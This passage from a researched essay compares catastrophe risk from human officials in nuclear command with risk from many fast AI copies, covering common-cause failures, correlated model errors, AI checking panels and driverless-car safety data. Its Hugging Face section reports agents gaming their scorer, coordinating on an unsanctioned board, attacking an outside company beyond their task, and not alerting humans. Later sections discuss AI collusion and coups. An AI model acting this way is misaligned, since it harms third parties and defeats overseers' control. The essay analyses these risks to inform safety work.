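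Institutions also try to keep unreliable people out of these posts. Under the US Personnel Reliability Program, which does not cover the president, commanders certify everyone who works with nuclear weapons and remove people for reasons such as heavy drinking, drug use, mental illness or misconduct. In the later decades of the Cold War they removed several thousand people a year, or roughly 3% to 5% of those in the programme. This rate shows how often people become unfit for such work. It is not a catastrophe rate, because few of those people would have tried to start a war. If 4% became unfit each year and each stayed in post for three months before removal, about 1% of the people on duty would be unfit at any time, and two people paired at random would both be unfit about once in 10,000 pairings.

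Pairing people reduces the risk this much only if they fail independently. If each of the four crews at Minot had a separate 1% chance of missing the warheads, all four would miss them once in 100 million times. But every crew believed the missiles were unarmed, and each later crew could assume the previous one had checked. Suppose the first crew misses the warheads 1% of the time, and each later crew then skips the check half the time. The chance that all four fail is 0.01 × 0.5³, or one in 800. Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together because they share a defect.

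Podvig describes a case from the mid-1970s in which people did fail independently. A technical fault sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. If they had all followed the same rule as the centre that obeyed, all of them would have gone on alert.

Having time to notice a mistake helps only if someone can act on it. The missiles at Barksdale sat for nine hours without doing any damage. For several minutes, the people outside the Germanwings cockpit knew that something was wrong but could not get in. Brzezinski thought Carter would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation in a nuclear attack. Soviet planners gained time by deciding to retaliate only after the first explosions, which meant accepting that a real attack would destroy many of their missiles.

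Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. This would have made the co-pilot's plan harder to carry out, but BEA's list of earlier crashes includes some that a second person could not prevent. In 1982 a Japan Airlines captain with schizophrenia pushed the controls forward while the co-pilot tried to pull back, and 24 people died. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain crashed with the co-pilot beside him, killing 44.

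Removal from office works best against slow failures. A heavy drinker may show symptoms for months, whereas a president could order a launch long before Congress or the cabinet could meet. The threat of removal can also lead people to hide their problems. The BEA thinks the Germanwings co-pilot probably feared losing his right to fly, and he had no specific insurance against the loss of income. Punishment deters people who expect to live to suffer it, but not someone planning suicide. It can also discourage people from admitting what went wrong. Petrov said he received no official reward because someone would then have had to take the blame for the faulty system.

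Institutions often improve after a failure. NORAD built a separate site for testing software after the November 1979 alarm, and it launched no fighters during the false alert the following June. Soviet engineers rewrote the program that had misread the sunlight. After the Minot incident, the U.S. Air Force ordered inspections at every unit that could handle nuclear weapons and removed commanders from their posts.

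Some problems remained after these reforms. In 1985 GAO found that NORAD's "false events have not stopped". The Defense Science Board noted that the Pentagon had received credible warnings about declining attention to nuclear weapons for at least a decade before the Minot incident, with little lasting response. Kristensen reported in *Defense Science Board* that a further review, three and a half years after the incident, found progress but also serious remaining problems.

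### Design or luck

Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, warned President Carter in 1980 that another malfunction might someday cause another false alert. But he was confident that the people who read the warning data left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Marshall Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, had been disturbed by what he called "complacency" about such alerts. General George Butler, who took over the US Strategic Air Command in 1991, later said that the world had escaped nuclear war by "some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention", and suspected that divine intervention had contributed most.

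Social scientists have had a similar argument about dangerous technology in general. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their staff are. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow. They are also tightly coupled, so one event quickly leads to the next and nobody has time to step in.

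A university is complex but can usually correct its mistakes later, and a dam is tightly coupled but fails in ways engineers understand. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs two incompatible kinds of management, because unexpected interactions require local staff who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures. Adding safeguards may not help, since each one adds complexity. Perrow called an accident "normal" if it is inherent in the system, even if it happens rarely. He concluded that people should give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

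Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley, known as the high-reliability school, studied organisations that seemed to do better than this theory suggests, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited leaders who put safety first, constant training, staff with overlapping duties, and junior workers with the authority to act. On a carrier, even a low-ranking sailor can stop a landing. But carriers land aircraft thousands of times a year, so crews discover many mistakes while they are still small. Nobody can practise nuclear war except in simulations, and a simulation caused the false alarm of November 1979.

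The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near-accidents, some of them caused by safeguards, in what should have been an easy case for the optimists because no accidental war had occurred. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he took for an intruder, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving on to the runway and flashing his headlights.

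Sagan also criticised Brown's confidence. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 might have been much more dangerous during a political crisis or Soviet missile tests. He thought officials blamed a cheap chip or the wrong tape because they were reluctant to admit that their organisations had failed. La Porte replied that the high-reliability school had never claimed serious accidents were impossible and had only described what organisations do to make them rare.

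Both sides can therefore accept the same list of near-accidents and disagree about how close each one came to disaster. One way to judge this is to ask what else would have had to go wrong. In 1983 the General Staff would have had to believe the alarm, the leadership to act on it, and someone to abandon the plan to wait for explosions. This supports Podvig's view that the most important protection was a deliberate decision not to launch on warning. American planners, by contrast, weakened the requirement to confirm an attack when they adopted an option to launch while under attack in the late 1970s, according to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair.

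Podvig also credits Soviet operators' tendency to disbelieve their warning equipment, which they knew was unreliable. Nobody designed this safeguard. Better equipment would have produced fewer false alarms, but operators might have been more likely to trust the ones that remained. Podvig thinks that nuclear command probably has both of Perrow's properties, and that secrecy makes it harder for institutions to learn from their mistakes.

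Eighty years without a nuclear war cannot settle how much of this was luck, since that record fits very different yearly risks.

### Why people tolerate the risk

Sometimes people tolerate a risk because they have weighed it against the benefits. Aviation doctors do this openly with a "1% rule", which lets pilots fly in a two-person crew if their chance of sudden medical incapacity is no more than 1% per year, or roughly one in a million per hour. The rule assumes that about a tenth of a flight is critical and that the other pilot fails to take over safely one time in 100. Multiplying the three numbers gives one fatal accident per billion flight hours. The calculation fails for a pilot who locks the other one out, because the chance that the other pilot fails to take over is then nearly 100%.

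BEA reports that the Aerospace Medical Association thought extensive psychiatric evaluation at pilots' routine check-ups would be neither productive nor cost-effective, though it recommended more attention to their mental health. People who dislike the remaining risk can choose not to fly.

According to Podvig, Soviet engineers also set an explicit limit, designing their command system so that an unauthorised launch would be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. This limit resembles the asteroid test that Kent criticised. The engineers worked in secret, so the people at risk could not object to the limit, and nobody could have confirmed from experience that the system met it.

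People may also tolerate a danger because they see no safer alternative. Supporters of giving the president sole authority argue that a group might take too long to decide during an attack. But Podvig thinks the Soviet leader almost certainly could not order a launch alone and had to hold a conference call, probably with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Waiting for several people and for the first explosions was also dangerous, because an attack might kill the leaders before they could reply. The Soviet Union therefore built a backup system called Perimeter, which could send launch orders directly to missile silos. Even if there were no better way to control existing weapons, that would not be a reason to accept a similar risk from something people have not yet built.

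In other cases nobody decided that the risk was acceptable. In August 1945, after the destruction of Nagasaki, Truman took the decision to use atomic bombs away from military commanders and reserved it for himself. A bomb then took hours to deliver. Long-range missiles later cut the time for a decision to minutes, but the president kept the same authority. Congress has never set a maximum acceptable chance that a president will launch by mistake.

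Many people do not accept this arrangement. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, was so worried about President Nixon's state of mind that he told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order, although he had no clear legal power to stop one. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills to prevent a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress has declared war. William Perry, another former defence secretary, has called for an end to sole authority. Opponents of such changes worry that enemies would doubt America's ability to respond, and some retired commanders point out that officers can already refuse an illegal order. But an order based on a false warning could be legal, and officers would have only minutes to discover the error.

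## What greater capability, speed and numbers do to an error rate

Few people have ever been able to start a nuclear war, and they seldom face a decision that might start one. An AI that was just as reliable in each decision could cause far more catastrophes, because its owners could run thousands of copies at once, each working faster than a person. But a more capable AI might also make fewer mistakes and help people protect themselves from the rest.

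### Speed and numbers

An official who makes ten grave decisions a year, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, causes one every 1,000 years on average. If 10,000 copies of an AI are just as reliable and each makes 1,000 such decisions a year, together they make ten million decisions and cause about 1,000 catastrophes a year, or about one every nine hours. Because they make a million times as many decisions as the official, they would need an error rate a million times lower, or one in ten billion per decision, to cause catastrophes only as often as the official does.

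A rate of 1,000 catastrophes a year implies a 94% chance of at least one on the first day. The total would never reach 1,000, because an irrecoverable catastrophe would end the series, and people would presumably switch the copies off after any other kind.

Companies already run AI on this scale. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked simultaneously on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and had a proof after about 88 hours. They sent 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens of text. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 3,000 years to read it all. If one message in a million had contained a serious mistake, the agents would have sent about three such messages.

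A mistake in a proof kills nobody, and OpenAI had the final proof checked by computer. Still, the project was unlike any government department in how quickly it changed. When a related result made Navier–Stokes look promising, OpenAI moved agents over from other problems within days. It also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model mid-task. If a new version has a different error rate, the rate changes for every copy at once, and a safety record collected with the old version may no longer apply.

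The weak point in the calculation about the official is the figure of ten million grave decisions. Running more copies of an AI does not increase the number of decisions about launching nuclear weapons. If 10,000 copies shared the official's ten decisions a year, they would cause one catastrophe per 1,000 years, the same rate as the official. More copies raise the danger only if they receive new powers or find ways to do serious harm from ordinary jobs.

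Speed is dangerous even if the number of decisions stays the same, because people have less time to catch a mistake. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned that the 1979–80 warning was false. The Navier–Stokes agents sent more than eight messages a second on average, so a supervisor who spent a minute on one message would have found about 500 new ones waiting. Other AIs could read that fast, but they might make the same mistakes as the agents they were checking.

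### Shared defects

Three checkers that each miss 1% of errors will all miss the same error once in a million cases, provided they fail independently. But if a tenth of each checker's failures come from a defect that all three have, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³,

or about one in 1,000. Nearly all of this comes from the first term, the common-cause failures. More checkers with the same defect would shrink only the second term, so even 100 of them would fail together about once in 1,000 cases. To bring the first term down to one in a million, the checkers could share no more than one failure in 10,000.

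Copies of a model have identical weights (the numbers it learned in training), so they differ only in their inputs and in the random draws that select each word. How often they fail together depends on whether the inputs or the random draws cause the failures. If a model fails at random in 1% of attempts at any case, three copies given the same case will rarely all fail. If it fails 1% of the time because it always misjudges the same 1% of cases, all three copies will fail on those cases, so using three is no more reliable than using one.

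Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each kind of error real models make. They tested leading models from mid-2025 on exam questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

"The Hot Mess of AI" divides a model's errors into bias, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. It defines incoherence as the share of error due to variance. In all the models and tasks tested, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their errors were at least as incoherent as those of smaller models. The paper concludes that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. It gives the example of an AI that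 means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

Copies of a model are more useful as checkers when its errors are incoherent, because averaging n independent attempts divides the variance by n but does not change the bias. If variance makes up 90% of the error, averaging nine attempts removes 80% of the total. If it makes up 10%, averaging nine attempts removes only about 9%. Hägele and colleagues warn that averaging may be impractical when actions are irreversible. Copies could vote before one of them acts, but someone would have to recognise in advance that the action was irreversible.

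Incoherence is a bigger problem when copies act separately. If 10,000 copies make errors at random, at least one is almost certain to err, whereas copies that share a single fault usually all behave well and occasionally all fail together. The study also cannot measure how often a model would act on a hidden aim, because its method needs tasks with a known right answer.

A model's random errors don't seem to cluster. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali found none when drawing each answer independently, but did find them when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A company that gives 10,000 copies of a model the same instructions may therefore add a common cause of failure to any faults already in the weights.

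Using different models as checkers helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs drawn from hundreds of models on the questions both got wrong. Two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of these questions. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts how often two models give the same wrong answer among all cases where at least one is wrong. This measure suits checking better, since a second model is useful only if it exposes the first one's errors. The paper reports that differences in how models were made predict how much they fail together. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study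 of AI judging panels whose title gives its result, *Nine judges, two effective votes*.

The correlation between accurate models' failures offsets some of the benefit of their accuracy. Suppose, as an invented example, that three checkers each improve from a 1% failure rate to 0.1%, while the proportion of each checker's failures that all three share grows from a tenth to a half. The chance that all three fail then only halves, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, even though each checker fails a tenth as often.

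### The break-in at Hugging Face

These studies mostly concern wrong answers to test questions, but an incident in July 2026 involved misbehavior by many copies. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators were two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research.

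Only a small percentage of the agents took part in the attack. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90% joined. Many had been given exercises that were unintentionally impossible to solve as instructed, and they were looking for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. The investigators examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 sought to help other agents. An AI assigned these motives, and METR did not have time to check them carefully.

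Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but reasoned that its own task was impossible, adding, "peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that refused to take part and another that stopped short of deleting or rebooting the company's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. In a few cases, agents considered alerting people, but none did.

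If every agent had an independent 90% chance of joining, a rule that let any one of three agents veto the attack would have stopped it only 27% of the time. But the agents' choices were not independent, because they had similar training and exercises and could see others joining. The share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. In the Soviet false alert of the 1970s, by contrast, only one of about 30 command centres obeyed the mistaken order.

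The exercises were part of the shared cause. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation* argued that impossible tasks are a well-known way to make agents cheat, and that 30% to 40% of the exercises' target programs could not be exploited as intended. If so, better exercises might have prevented the incident without any change to the model, and one mistake by the people who set the tasks affected thousands of agents at once.

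The investigators also had a common-cause problem. The records were too long for three people to read in six days, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Greenblatt (2026) estimates accounted for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. One AI analyst did not make clear that an agent's message was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators saw no evidence that either did this on purpose. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists among its lessons that security controls must be "independent of one another".

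OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation covered, agreed on the list of questions with the investigators and could remove non-public information from the report. One commenter argued that nobody should call such a report independent. The agreed scope left out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so the incident provides little evidence about their catastrophe rate. But it is relevant to how many grave decisions AIs will face, because about 700 of these agents decided to attack another company when OpenAI had not asked any of them to make that decision.

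### How risk accumulates over time

Even a small yearly risk adds up to a large one if it stays constant for long enough. With a constant 0.1% chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe each year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years (0.999^1000). If the yearly chance starts at 0.1% but halves every decade, the first decade contributes about 1%, the second 0.5% and the third 0.25%. The total approaches 2%, so humanity has about a 98% chance of surviving 1,000 years or any longer period.

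For small yearly risks p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the chance of surviving them all is roughly

e^−(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …).

Humanity therefore has a chance of surviving forever only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. A risk that falls every year may not fall fast enough. If the risk in year n is 0.1% divided by n, the total grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain.

| Yearly chance of irrecoverable catastrophe | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 10,000 years |
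|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.1%, halving every century | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| 0.1%, halving every decade | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.1% divided by the number of the year | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The last row has the best figures in the table, even though its pattern is one of the two that end in certain catastrophe. The chance of survival would take more than 10^300 years to fall to one half. Over any period people can plan for, the size of the sum matters more than whether it is finite.

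Aviation shows that an industry can halve its risk repeatedly over decades. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, writes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that about one commercial flight in 16 million has a fatal accident, and that deaths per passenger-kilometre fell roughly a hundredfold in 50 years. The death rate therefore halved about every seven and a half years. Barak doubts that AI developers will have 50 years. They also could not learn from an irrecoverable catastrophe the way aviation engineers learned from crashes.

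Growth in the use of AI makes the target harder to reach. If the number of grave decisions doubles every year, there will be 1,024 times as many after a decade. For the yearly risk to halve over the same decade, the error rate per decision must fall by a factor of 2,048.

All of these figures depend on the assumption that the risk in each year is independent of the risk in other years. Uncertainty about one model's hidden aims doesn't fit that assumption, because the same uncertainty carries over from year to year. But developers replace their models often, and each new model may bring a new uncertainty.

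### Wider harm and rarer errors

The Germanwings crash killed 150 people. A failure that killed all eight billion people would have to be about 53 million times rarer to cause the same expected number of deaths. Greater capability may well make errors rarer, but there is no reason to expect the error rate to fall by the same factor as the harm from each error rises.

A more capable AI can cause deliberate harm more often even if it attempts it less often, because more of its attempts succeed. In an invented example, a weak AI attempts a catastrophe in one decision out of 1,000 and succeeds in one attempt out of a million, so its catastrophe rate is one in a billion per decision. A stronger AI attempts one 100 times less often but succeeds half the time, so its catastrophe rate is 5,000 times higher. The result depends on how often attempts succeed, and therefore on how well people can defend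 themselves.

Barak argues from this that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. The harm an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else. North Korea has more than 50 nuclear bombs and a hostile government, and with its present weapons it might have ruled the world 200 years ago. Today it is poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger. Barak concedes that a lone superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to. But if many people and governments have superintelligent AI, he thinks the outcome depends on how much computing power goes to defence and how much to attack. He also expects the difficulty of an attack to rise faster than its size, since killing 1,000 people at once is harder than killing the same number in many small attacks.

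Contagious disease is an exception to that last claim, because it spreads without further work by the attacker. Critics of Barak's essay also object that defenders must find an answer to every new weapon in time. If ten dangerous technologies appear and defenders have an independent 95% chance of stopping each, they stop all ten only about 60% of the time. A defence that is possible in principle may also come too late. People could build something to deflect an asteroid today, but they could not have built it in 1825. Barak answers that he does not promise safety and claims only that people can contain hostile AIs if the other AIs are overwhelmingly stronger, as the United States is compared with North Korea.

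Shared defects weaken even this modest claim. Someone who expects 1% of superintelligent AIs to be unaligned might mean that one in every 100 will be, in which case the other 99 can restrain it. They might instead mean that there is a 1% chance that nearly all of them will be, because most are copies of a few models with similar training. If that happened, hardly any aligned AIs would exist to defend anyone, and spending more on defence would only add more unaligned copies. This second case underlies the kinds of decisive strategic advantage that Carlsmith attributes to sets of AIs. The agents at Hugging Face were closer to the second case, since nearly all those in the same situation made the same choice.

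### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also hope to rely on defence, but they do not expect superintelligence as people usually imagine it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people will keep control of important decisions. They argue that a system would have to prove reliable in minor jobs before anyone gave it a major one. For example, nobody would put a robot in charge of a factory if it had stolen paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly.

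Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing in advance so that failures do less damage. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show the model whether the sender is a marketer or a thief. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message, and Narayanan and Kapoor think similar defences would protect people from unaligned AI. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because many products would then depend on the same model and share its flaws. Computer worms exploited a similar uniformity in the 2000s, when so many machines ran Windows.

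The research on correlated errors supports their warning about uniformity, but it also suggests that several competing models might not provide much variety. The Hugging Face incident is a problem for their argument that AI must earn access to consequential decisions, because the agents broke in without being given access. Hugging Face eventually shut the agents out with ordinary defences, but by then the attack had lasted about two days and most of the agents had already stopped running, for reasons METR could not determine.

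Resilience is also less useful against irrecoverable catastrophe than against other kinds. Backups and emergency plans are worthless if nobody can recover, and only measures that prevent a failure from spreading would still help. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of the measures they favour, such as releasing powerful models for anyone to download, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend adopting these measures cautiously and being ready to change course, on the assumption that AI will not suddenly become far more powerful. If it did, people might not have time to change course.

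### Reliable institutions from unreliable AIs

Another proposal is to assume that some AIs will be unreliable and to contain them with institutions. Engineers build dependable computer networks out of machines that break down, and governments build fairly dependable courts and police forces out of fallible people. Similarly, a company with a data centre full of AIs could divide up their duties and have them check and investigate one another. If one AI in 1,000 is unaligned and every important action needs the approval of a majority of five AIs chosen at random, unaligned AIs will make up the majority in about one vote in 100 million.

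This figure assumes that the unaligned AIs are scattered at random. If there is instead a one-in-1,000 chance that all the AIs are unaligned, the panel fails with that probability, whatever its size. Using models from different developers would help to the extent that their faults differ. Human institutions such as juries have an advantage here because their members do not have identical brains.

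Safety researchers disagree about how much AI developers can learn from established engineering. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who called the rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes smart people have made. The essay replies that hardly anyone working on the alignment of artificial general intelligence proposes to start by writing a specification, a statement of exactly what the system must do. A commenter on the essay said this might surprise people because companies already write very long specifications for chatbots. A specification would give AI checkers something definite to enforce, but it would not ensure that they enforced it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often knew that they were exceeding their instructions.

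The institution would also have to keep its members from colluding. Human conspirators risk being reported by any colleague they approach. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents saw messages about the attack and none told a person, though a few may have kept quiet because they saw no way to reach one. A company could give every agent a simple way to report the others and reward those that did. It would then need to find out whether agents still reported each other when they believed nobody was testing them.

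## Whether human error rates are a fair standard for AI

The substitution argument starts from the fact that an AI can make fatal mistakes and still be safer than the person it replaces. Suppose a job will be done whether a human or an AI does it. The human causes some harm h times per unit of exposure, and the AI would cause the same harm a times, where a is smaller than h but not zero. Over n units of exposure, keeping the human causes n(h − a) more harms than switching to the AI. If the harms are deaths, rejecting the AI because it sometimes kills people means choosing more deaths.

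In *How safe is safe enough*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) cite an estimate of 37,000 deaths on US roads in 2018. If driverless cars that were 10% safer had replaced every driver, about 3,700 of those people would have lived. In a 2017 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Groves calculated that allowing driverless cars as soon as they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Some of the extra lives would be saved because cars on the road supply the data that engineers need to improve them.

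### Driverless cars

Britain has written a human standard for self-driving vehicles into law. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (*Statement of safety principles*) requires the transport secretary to draw up principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without them.

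*Automated vehicles* (2026), a draft the government published for consultation in June 2026, calls an expectation of zero collisions unrealistic. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The government chose the first, which is stricter than the average because average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some respondents wanted an even higher standard, but the government answered that nobody had defined one and that requiring one would delay the expected safety benefits.

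The draft contains no numerical target. British trials are too small to yield statistically significant crash rates in the near future, and crash statistics become available only after a vehicle is on the road. Officials would instead judge how a vehicle behaves, for example whether it anticipates hazards and obeys traffic law.

The United States has much more data, mainly because of Waymo, whose taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. They had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. They had about 183 crashes involving any injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 that human drivers would have had.

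These are the company's own calculations, but outside researchers found similar results. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety describes its study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

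The researchers had to adjust the crash counts to compare automated cars fairly with human drivers, because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people fail to report around half of all crashes. Of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies, the researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22%. Counting all 736 would have made the cars' crash rate look more than four times as high.

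Human error rates also vary by location. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A driverless taxi in Phoenix could therefore have three times as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers there and still look safer than human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo adjusts its benchmarks for where its cars drive and excludes freeways, but it says that no perfect comparison exists.

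An overall rate can also hide large differences between situations. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier study by the company, sorted crashes into eleven types. In Waymo's latest figures, its cars have 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle runs into the back of another. (The count ignores who was at fault, so it includes crashes that other drivers caused.)

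This is strong evidence that a machine can do a dangerous job with far fewer injuries than the people who usually do it, and that banning cars like Waymo's would lead to more injuries. It doesn't prove that Waymo's cars meet the British standard, because the American comparisons use the average driver. It is also of little use for judging other companies, which do not publish their mileage.

### What makes the comparison valid

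The substitution argument works for driverless taxis because they come close to meeting six conditions.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Same post | The AI adds a risk instead of replacing one | Mostly met, though some passengers would otherwise have taken a train |
| Same exposure | A low rate hides a larger number of failures | Met when the rates are per mile on similar roads |
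| Same severity | The AI fails less often but kills more people | Met for a single crash |
| Same chance of recovery | Nobody can correct the AI's failure | Met, since a company can take its cars off the road |
| Equally independent failures | One defect makes every copy fail together | Not met, because the cars share software |
| A known rate for both | People compare two guesses | Met for injuries, but not yet for deaths |

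Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, their true rate could be up to about 1.1 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence (by the rule of three), which is no better than the human rate of about one.

A superhuman AI would meet few of these conditions. Most such systems would not replace a human in a job that already carries a risk of catastrophe. If a company builds an AI that can design new viruses, and no human was doing that job, then h is zero and the AI prevents no human errors, however careful it is. The comparison with presidents has the same weakness, because the world faces both risks unless an AI replaces the president.

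An AI with the same error rate as a human official could also make far more errors in total, because its fast copies could make a million times as many grave decisions. Britain's second aim, safer roads overall, guards against a small version of this problem. If driverless cars caused 20% fewer deaths per mile but were so convenient that people travelled 30% further, total deaths would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

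How much harm an error can do depends on the position of whoever makes it. A president can already kill hundreds of millions of people with one order, so an AI with the same authority might do no more harm by mistake. But very few people hold that much power, and a superhuman AI might acquire it from an ordinary position. People can also recover from human failures in ways that might not work with an AI. Even a dictator whom nobody can remove eventually dies, and the successor may reverse the worst policies. An AI does not age, and it could copy itself to computers that its owners do not control. If people cannot recover from the failure, the part of the RAND argument that relies on learning no longer holds.

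Shared defects matter less for self-driving cars than for superhuman AI. If a bad software update made a whole fleet crash on the same day, total deaths over the years could still be lower than with human drivers, and the company could withdraw the update. When copies of a superhuman AI fail together, they can cause a catastrophe that separate failures would not. Suppose a country has 1,000 officials, each with a 1% chance of turning against it in a given year, and a coup needs 500 of them. If they decide independently, a coup will never happen in practice. If copies of one AI replace them, and that AI has a 0.1% chance of turning each year, each post is ten times safer, but the country faces a 0.1% chance of a coup every year.

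The record of presidents is too short to establish their catastrophe rate, and no superhuman AI has a record at all, so someone who says that an AI would be safer than a president is comparing subjective probabilities rather than known rates.

The argument is much stronger for a narrow job. An AI that only checked radar data for false alarms, and whose mistakes an officer could overrule, would meet most of the conditions, and engineers could measure its error rate on old recordings.

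A third option is often to use both a human and an AI. A radar operator with an AI assistant might be more reliable than either alone. But this can fail too. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, people who supervise partly automated cars lose attention because the work is monotonous, and many trust the technology too much.

### Which humans to compare with

The human baseline depends on which humans are counted. An average across all drivers includes drunk drivers, and an average across twentieth-century rulers includes Hitler, Stalin and Mao. An AI that caused mass death less often than the average ruler in that group might still be far more dangerous than a careful leader. For self-driving cars, the British draft requires comparison with drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obeying traffic rules. An equivalent rule for nuclear posts would compare an AI with officers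 who had passed reliability screening.

The comparison also depends on whether the baseline is one official, the whole institution around that official, or humanity's total risk of destroying itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official would order a mistaken nuclear launch once in 1,000 years of service and that staff stop 99 of every 100 such orders. The institution then makes one mistaken launch in 100,000 years. Suppose also that any such launch would end humanity, that humanity's total chance of destroying itself is 0.1% a year, and that an AI in the official's post would give a mistaken order once in 10,000 years.

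| Baseline | Yearly risk with the official | Yearly risk with the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken orders by one official | 0.1% | 0.01% | AI ten times safer |
| Mistaken launches, if staff cannot stop the AI's orders | 0.001% | 0.01% | AI ten times more dangerous |
| Mistaken launches, if staff stop 99% of the AI's mistaken orders | 0.001% | 0.0001% | AI ten times safer |
| Humanity's total risk, if staff cannot stop the AI's orders | 0.1% | 0.109% | AI slightly more dangerous |
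| The same, if the AI also removes a fifth of the other risks | 0.1% | 0.089% | AI slightly safer |

The AI makes the same number of mistakes in every row. The official's error rate doesn't account for the people who would have caught the errors, so the institution's error rate is a fairer baseline for an AI in a single post. The result of the comparison then depends on whether the same checks would work on an AI. Staff may stop a president's mistaken order because they can see that something is wrong, but they might assume that a superhuman AI knew something they did not.

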